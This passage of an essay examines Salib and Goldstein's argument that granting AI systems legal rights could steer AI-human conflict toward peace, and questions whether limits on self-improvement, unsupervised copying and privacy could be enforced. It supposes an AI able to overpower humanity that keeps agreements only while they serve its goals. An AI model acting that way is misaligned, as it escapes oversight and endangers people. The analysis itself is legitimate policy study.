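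An objection from international relations is that law matters little between powerful parties, since states often ignore international law when it suits them. Salib and Goldstein reply that companies, judges and police officers act within a legal system, and few would protect an AI system's property if it had no legal right to any. They add that even if law couldn't change what either side stood to gain, granting these rights could show that people intended to cooperate. In a game with both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium, such a signal, if believable, could be enough to bring about the peaceful one.

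They would still deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. Self-improvement could quickly shift the balance of power, copying could let AI systems vastly outnumber people, and privacy would make their strength harder to judge. These limits make sense under the bargaining model, but somebody has to enforce them. A court can hold a corporation to its contracts because the government behind the court is stronger than the corporation. No government would be stronger than an AI system that could reliably overpower humanity, so the system would keep its agreements only as long as they served its goals.
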